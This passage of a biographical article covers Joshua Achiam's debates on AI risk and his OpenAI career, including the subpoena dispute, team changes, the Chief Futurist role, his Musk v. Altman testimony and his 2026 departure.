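Achiam's argument that people would give AI resources willingly shows only that an AI may not need to fight its own user. But he also concluded that there would be no competition for resources, and so little risk of extinction from that source. Mowshowitz answered that if everyone tells an AI agent to make money, the agents will compete with one another on their owners' behalf. By February 2026 Achiam was himself warning that rival nations would race for computing power to get better strategic advice from AI, and that they would need ways to step back from a crisis.

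In July 2023 he complained that alignment researchers wanted AI to share human values but took little interest in what those values were. He asked whether they were protecting the human body, present-day political beliefs, or the freedom to change both, and if the last, which influences on people's opinions counted as legitimate. He called it a cop-out to say that such questions could wait until AI was sure not to kill everyone. Mowshowitz found this unfair to a group that had written about the problem for sixteen years. He argued that researchers should first learn to make an AI follow any chosen values, keep people alive and in control, and let them choose later. But that plan can't postpone all of Achiam's questions, because if an AI can shape what people want, keeping them free to choose requires some view of what a free choice is.

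The two men disagreed most about ordinary safety engineering. Achiam's 2021 dissertation urged AI researchers to learn from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and he wrote that same year that if the field adopted their practices, "we'll get there". Mowshowitz considered those practices necessary but far from sufficient. One reason to side with Mowshowitz is that the assessors in the Codex hazard analysis could rate only the hazards they had thought of. Achiam's later interest in risks beyond existing frameworks suggests that he too had come to see a gap in those practices.

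### Effective altruists and Yudkowsky

Several of these posts were part of Achiam's long quarrel with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. In one thread he advised effective altruists against seeking power because he considered their movement too dysfunctional. In another he defended them against the charge that they had only pretended to care about other causes.

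He was harshest about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had proposed an international agreement against building AGI, enforced as a last resort by airstrikes on rogue data centres. In March 2023 Achiam described this as a direct call for violence that would get AI researchers murdered. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that by this standard everyone who wants the police to enforce the law is advocating violence, and Mowshowitz agreed with him. They are right about what Yudkowsky proposed. Achiam's answer was more about how the proposal would sound to people who had just heard that AI developers were going to kill their children, a separate worry that Ngo's point doesn't resolve.

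### What the mission demands

As Head of Mission Alignment, Achiam wrote less about extinction and more about upheaval. In a January 2025 thread, he warned that AI would undo assumptions underlying politics, markets and personal relationships. He expected the change to show first in the prices of goods and labour, then in the strategies of companies and countries, and finally in what people think their lives are for. Achiam's *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age* (2025) reproduces the thread and a conference talk based on it.

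He had also come to think that technical methods could settle only part of what "safe" means. An algorithm can hold a robot to 25 unsafe steps per episode, but someone has to decide that 25 is acceptable. In the 2026 talk, he said that society has to negotiate what is acceptable for AI in general, and developers can then turn the result into specifications.

He applied the same idea to the company. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. The Foundation's stake in the corporation was worth about $130 billion. At the forum event that week, Achiam welcomed the money and said that the directors on the safety committee could consider only the mission when making safety decisions. He added that a company that wants to help all of humanity has to earn the approval and trust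 of a great many people, and that he approached this with some trepidation. Three weeks earlier he had said publicly that OpenAI was putting that trust at risk.

### The subpoenas

Nathan Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2025, while legislators were debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home at dinner time. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, its estranged co-founder, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Calvin made the subpoena public on 10 October, after the governor had signed the bill, and accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. NBC News'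 *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

Achiam answered the same day with a thread, in a personal capacity. He opened by saying that he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law…*). The full text appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* (2025). Achiam took no position on SB 53 but commended Calvin for speaking up. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and said that OpenAI could fight him on what was already public, but that it should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

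He compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, which concerned agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had exposed the agreements in 2024, and Achiam called him heroic for it. Achiam wrote that OpenAI had corrected that mistake quickly, and he drew the lesson that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He believed power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, so he was challenging this one.

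Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the controversy by defending the subpoenas. He said that Encode had joined the Musk case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said that subpoenas were routine and that the company had not opposed SB 53. He published the list of demands to show that they were about Musk. Several were, but one asked for all documents and communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, and another asked for everything about the company's governance. Kwon said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate.

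That may explain the wording, but it doesn't explain why a bill on AI safety was relevant to Musk's lawsuit. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, noted that three other groups had received subpoenas though they had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, all three had criticized the restructuring.

Achiam's protest could not have changed the demands, since Encode had already refused to hand over documents and Kwon said the period for collecting evidence had closed. But it was unusual for someone in his position. Mowshowitz, who still disagreed with him about AI risk, wrote that the public owed him "a large debt of gratitude". Achiam kept his post and spoke about the restructuring alongside Kwon at the end of the month. He told the audience that critics were wrong to think OpenAI insincere.

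### The end of the team

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (February 2026) reported that the company had closed the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Data Phoenix put the team at six or seven people and said its job was to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public. Achiam became Chief Futurist. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the other members would do similar work in their new teams.

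The argument that OpenAI retreated from safety rests mostly on the sequence of events. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and split up Brundage's AGI Readiness team that October, and Çıtak compared the closure of Achiam's team with that of Superalignment. Later in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which worried some observers of nonprofits. The comparison with Superalignment is weak because Achiam's team did not do technical alignment research. AGI Readiness is a closer match. Both teams worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for what OpenAI was building, and some of Brundage's projects went to Achiam's team when OpenAI split up AGI Readiness. OpenAI closed Achiam's team sixteen months later and has not said publicly what became of those projects.

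## Chief Futurist, trial witness and departure, 2026

Achiam had led a team of seven, but as Chief Futurist he had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. Achiam introduced the post in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (February 2026), an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter. He wrote that he would support OpenAI's mission by studying how the world will change in response to AI. He and Pruet would look for dangers early enough for others to act, and for benefits that people could bring about sooner if they knew what was possible.

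One of their main subjects was how AI might interact unexpectedly with world events and other sciences. Achiam drew a comparison with the web, which led to online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns and helped private firms get satellite intelligence that only militaries used to have. The pair also planned to study test-time compute, which means letting a model think for longer before it answers. Achiam thought this simple idea had surprising consequences for markets, investment, science and rivalry between nations.

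In an OpenAI Forum talk later that month, his first public appearance in the post, he called the role "novel and experimental" and described his daily work. He read widely, talked to specialists and policymakers, and wrote explanations for colleagues and the public. He and Pruet hoped to publish an essay about every two weeks. Inside OpenAI he joined discussions about how its technology would reach the world, and argued for what he thought was in the public interest. As he described it, his influence was advisory, as it had been at Mission Alignment. In court that May he called the job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to The Verge's post *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (2026).

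### The security paper

The same newsletter announced a paper on AI and international security that Achiam had written with Pruet and other OpenAI colleagues, including Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarised its argument there. Governments usually handle military risks one field at a time, for example by weighing attack against defence in computer security or studying how a nuclear crisis might escalate. AI doesn't fit any single field because it speeds up discovery, planning and forecasting in all of them. A state that uses it well could gain an advantage that keeps growing.

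Experts disagree about how fast this will happen. Some expect slow, steady progress and others sudden jumps, and Achiam and his co-authors consider the extent of that disagreement dangerous in itself. A government that can't tell how much AI has strengthened its rival may take a risk it would otherwise avoid, or prepare for an attack that nobody is planning. Baker connected this with what OpenAI calls "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for. If an army closed that gap quickly, the balance of power could shift before other countries revised their plans.

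Baker concluded that governments should not wait for certainty before acting. That advice is reasonable for a single government, but if every government hurries because its rivals might be ahead, each gives the others more reason to hurry. Armies may then come to rely on systems whose abilities Baker called "spiky", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others. Achiam addressed the danger of such a race more directly in the Forum talk.

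### AGI by degrees

At the talk, a White House Innovation Fellow asked how AGI would differ from the AI people already had. Achiam answered that it might not differ much, using the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. He discussed three shortcomings that researchers usually cite and expected all of them to shrink gradually.

AI still did worse than people on many less common tasks, and Achiam expected ordinary research to reduce their number. It also could not work alone for very long. He relied on measurements by METR, an independent evaluator that estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Achiam put the figure for the best models at roughly five to ten hours and said it had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a model that could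 manage eight-hour tasks would reach about 86 hours, or a little over two working weeks, after two years.

That trend supports Achiam's expectation of steady gains. It is weaker evidence that AI is close to doing most paid work, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half their assignments, and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

The remaining shortcoming was continual learning, the ability to learn from a few experiences. Achiam noted that GPT-3 could already pick up a pattern from its prompt, and he expected this ability to grow as models took on longer tasks. He may be right, but a model that learns only from its prompt loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, unlike an employee who remembers last month's mistakes. Achiam told the audience to treat OpenAI's researchers as the real authorities on this.

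He expected that within a couple of years people would look back and agree that AI had crossed the threshold, though they might struggle to say when. This fits his older doubts about a sudden "hard take off", even though he now thought AGI was much nearer. If nobody can identify the moment when AGI arrives, a law or company policy triggered only by its arrival may never take effect, though he did not spell out this consequence.

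### Safety nets and access

Achiam sorted the effects of AI into four areas: social life, the economy, science and technology, and security. He thought a change in one would spread to the others. For example, a new material from a laboratory may make a product much cheaper to manufacture. Firms using the old method then adapt or close, and the towns that depended on them have to reorganise.

He compared AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which made societies richer but also did considerable harm. Industrial cities had filthy air and water until people identified the problem, argued about it and set new standards, and he hoped people would do the same for AI. He acknowledged that speed is the difficulty. Agriculture took millennia to spread and industry took centuries, whereas AI went from producing near-gibberish in 2015 to solving hard research problems in 2025. If people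 still take decades to agree on standards, the comparison is much less comforting than he made it sound.

Achiam was also unsure that markets would adjust quickly enough on their own, as they normally do when new firms replace old ones and workers eventually find other jobs. He favoured expanding social safety nets or inventing new ones, but did not say what a new one would look like or who would pay for it.

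His other remedy was to give people access to AI and teach them to use it. He discussed how IBM's share price fell about 10% after talk that an AI product might soon write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still use. IBM has many of the remaining COBOL experts, so investors feared for its business. Achiam suspected that AI would instead help IBM, because customers already trusted it with this work and the new tools would let its experts do more of it.

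That could well be true of IBM. But if each expert can maintain three times as much code, the company will need fewer of them unless demand grows just as fast, and a programmer who loses her job will not get it back by learning to use the tool that replaced her. Access helps most where people have unmet needs or customers of their own. For everyone else, the safety nets matter more. OpenAI also sells wider access, so this part of Achiam's advice required no sacrifice from his employer, though that doesn't make him wrong.

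Achiam said that automation might one day supply everyone's basic goods and services at little or no cost, and called this perhaps the most important thing in the world to aim for. Conversations with people outside the industry who worked around the clock to make ends meet had strengthened his belief in this goal.

### Thinking longer than a rival

Achiam's most developed argument in the talk was about test-time compute and war. A model that answers at once gives something like a gut reaction, but with more time it can explore and compare several possibilities. This helps with a hard mathematical problem, though not with a question about the weather. More thinking takes more computing power, so whoever has more chips can get better answers from the same model.

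He then asked the audience to imagine two AI chess players, one looking ten moves ahead and the other five. The first will almost always win. If nations come to rely on AI for strategic advice, a nation with much more computing power than its rival should likewise produce better plans, so each has a reason to match or exceed the other's supply of chips. A country falling behind may feel threatened, and the contest for chips could itself cause conflict.

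The chess comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so a deeper search reliably finds better moves. A government planning for a crisis doesn't know what its opponent has or wants, and a model that thinks ten times as long about wrong information may only become more confident in a wrong answer. Achiam acknowledged that turning very long thinking into better results would take more research. But his warning holds even if the advantage is small, because governments that believe in it will still race for chips.

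He compared the situation to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out what nuclear weapons and missiles meant for war and how to calm a crisis once it had begun. He wanted similar research on AI, with an "off ramp" ready for each way that competition over computing power might turn dangerous. The summary that OpenAI published with the recording leaves out the off ramps and presents the rivalry as a reason to invest in computing capacity "as a foundation of national power and global stability". The difference is considerable, because each rival would build more capacity anyway, and Achiam was asking how they could avoid frightening one another while they did it.

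In April he appeared with Altman and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet at another Forum event. OpenAI (2026) still described him as Head of Mission Alignment in his biography for the event.

### The jackass trophy

In May 2026 Achiam testified as a witness for OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused his former partners of abandoning the charity they had founded together. Seven months earlier Achiam had publicly criticised OpenAI for using the case to demand documents from small nonprofits, though he had also said that the company was entitled to fight Musk.

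Achiam testified about a staff meeting in February 2018, when he had been a full-time employee for about two months. In his account, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI chief futurist Joshua Achiam testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), Musk told 50 to 60 employees that he was leaving because Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for the best AI researchers, which gave him a conflict of interest. Musk also said that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's path and wanted to pursue AGI in his own way because he feared that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam and others in the room thought that racing towards AGI sounded reckless. Achiam challenged Musk, who called him a jackass.

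Musk had testified that he might have told someone "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way, but denied calling anyone a jackass. "This was not friendly," Achiam testified, and he thought Musk was simply upset at being challenged, Field and Lopatto reported from the courtroom. At the next meeting, Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, had given Achiam a trophy for standing up to Musk. It looks like a children's sports trophy, but is topped with the back half of a donkey and inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

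Musk's lawyer showed in cross-examination that Achiam had a financial interest in OpenAI. He owned shares worth millions of dollars and had already sold others for more than $10 million. She also asked whether he knew that OpenAI's employees were the best paid in the history of start-ups. The jury had good reason to consider Achiam's financial interest, since he stood to lose money if OpenAI lost the case.

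The trophy is useful evidence because his colleagues gave it to him soon afterwards, years before anyone was trying to win a lawsuit. It makes the claim that nothing happened hard to believe, and it shows that people who were there took the exchange to be about safety. It doesn't establish Musk's tone of voice. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the lawyers discuss the trophy in front of the jury but ruled that jurors would not see even a photograph of it unless Musk's side gave her a reason to admit it, according to *Here's the jackass trophy that the jury didn't get to see* (2026).

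OpenAI's lawyers wanted the story because Musk was presenting his lawsuit as an effort to protect the world from dangerous AI. Achiam's account suggests that Musk had little patience when a safety researcher questioned his plans in 2018. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was any more careful after Musk left, and it has little to do with whether the company broke its promises as a charity. The court ruled against Musk, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* notes.

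### Leaving OpenAI

On 7 July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month, after nearly nine years there. Lü Qian (2026) summarised his farewell post in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Achiam wrote that no particular event had caused the decision and that he had been considering it for a long time. He thought he could pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory because the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become. He still believed in a future of peace and unprecedented prosperity, and said he would keep working towards it wherever he went next. He closed with a tribute to AGI safety.

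Lü read the departure differently. The report's title refers to a widening rift between commerce and safety at OpenAI, and the text lists Achiam among members of the company's "safety faction" who had left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Mira Murati. Murati fits that description less well than Sutskever and Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, because she was chief technology officer, with responsibilities far wider than safety. Lü also cited unnamed industry figures who thought that OpenAI's preparations to go public, and its turn towards business customers and programming tools, were eroding its early ideals.

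The evidence for a pattern grew stronger over the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), published in mid-August, listed Achiam's exit with three others: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed for less than a year. Losing so many senior people in such a short time is a loss of experience, whatever their reasons for leaving. The other exits don't explain why Achiam left, and he had not run technical safety work for some time.

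His silence about any quarrel is also hard to interpret. Someone with valuable shares in a company about to go public has a motive to leave politely. But Achiam had criticised OpenAI in October 2025, when he believed doing so might end his career there, so he was evidently willing to complain in public when he thought it mattered. His own explanation therefore deserves some weight.

Another possible explanation is a change inside the company. On 6 July, the day before Achiam's announcement, Dean Ball was due to start at OpenAI as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball, a writer on AI policy who had worked at the White House in 2025, had announced his appointment in June. Ball (2026) said the team would help OpenAI's leaders shape policy on the most advanced AI. In *That Untravell'd World*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he listed the team's subjects as catastrophic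 risk, self-improving AI, the effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society.

Achiam had dealt with much of this too, but he had described his own part as giving his "two cents". Ball's team had a more definite place in the company. It was to report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had defended the subpoenas that Achiam criticised, and would work on OpenAI's internal governance as well as proposals for new laws. Ball expected to work closely with technical staff, lawyers and the Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from OpenAI's models.

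No public statement from Achiam or Ball connects Ball's appointment to Achiam's departure, although the timing could suggest that OpenAI had replaced him. Achiam wrote that he had been thinking of leaving for a long time. He may have decided before Ball's appointment, or the new team may have influenced his decision. When he announced his departure, OpenAI had not said whether anyone else would become Chief Futurist.

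Mowshowitz, who had earlier disagreed with Achiam about the risk of extinction, gave the farewell its own section in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter. He summarized it in the table of contents as "Never stop", the first two words on the trophy.
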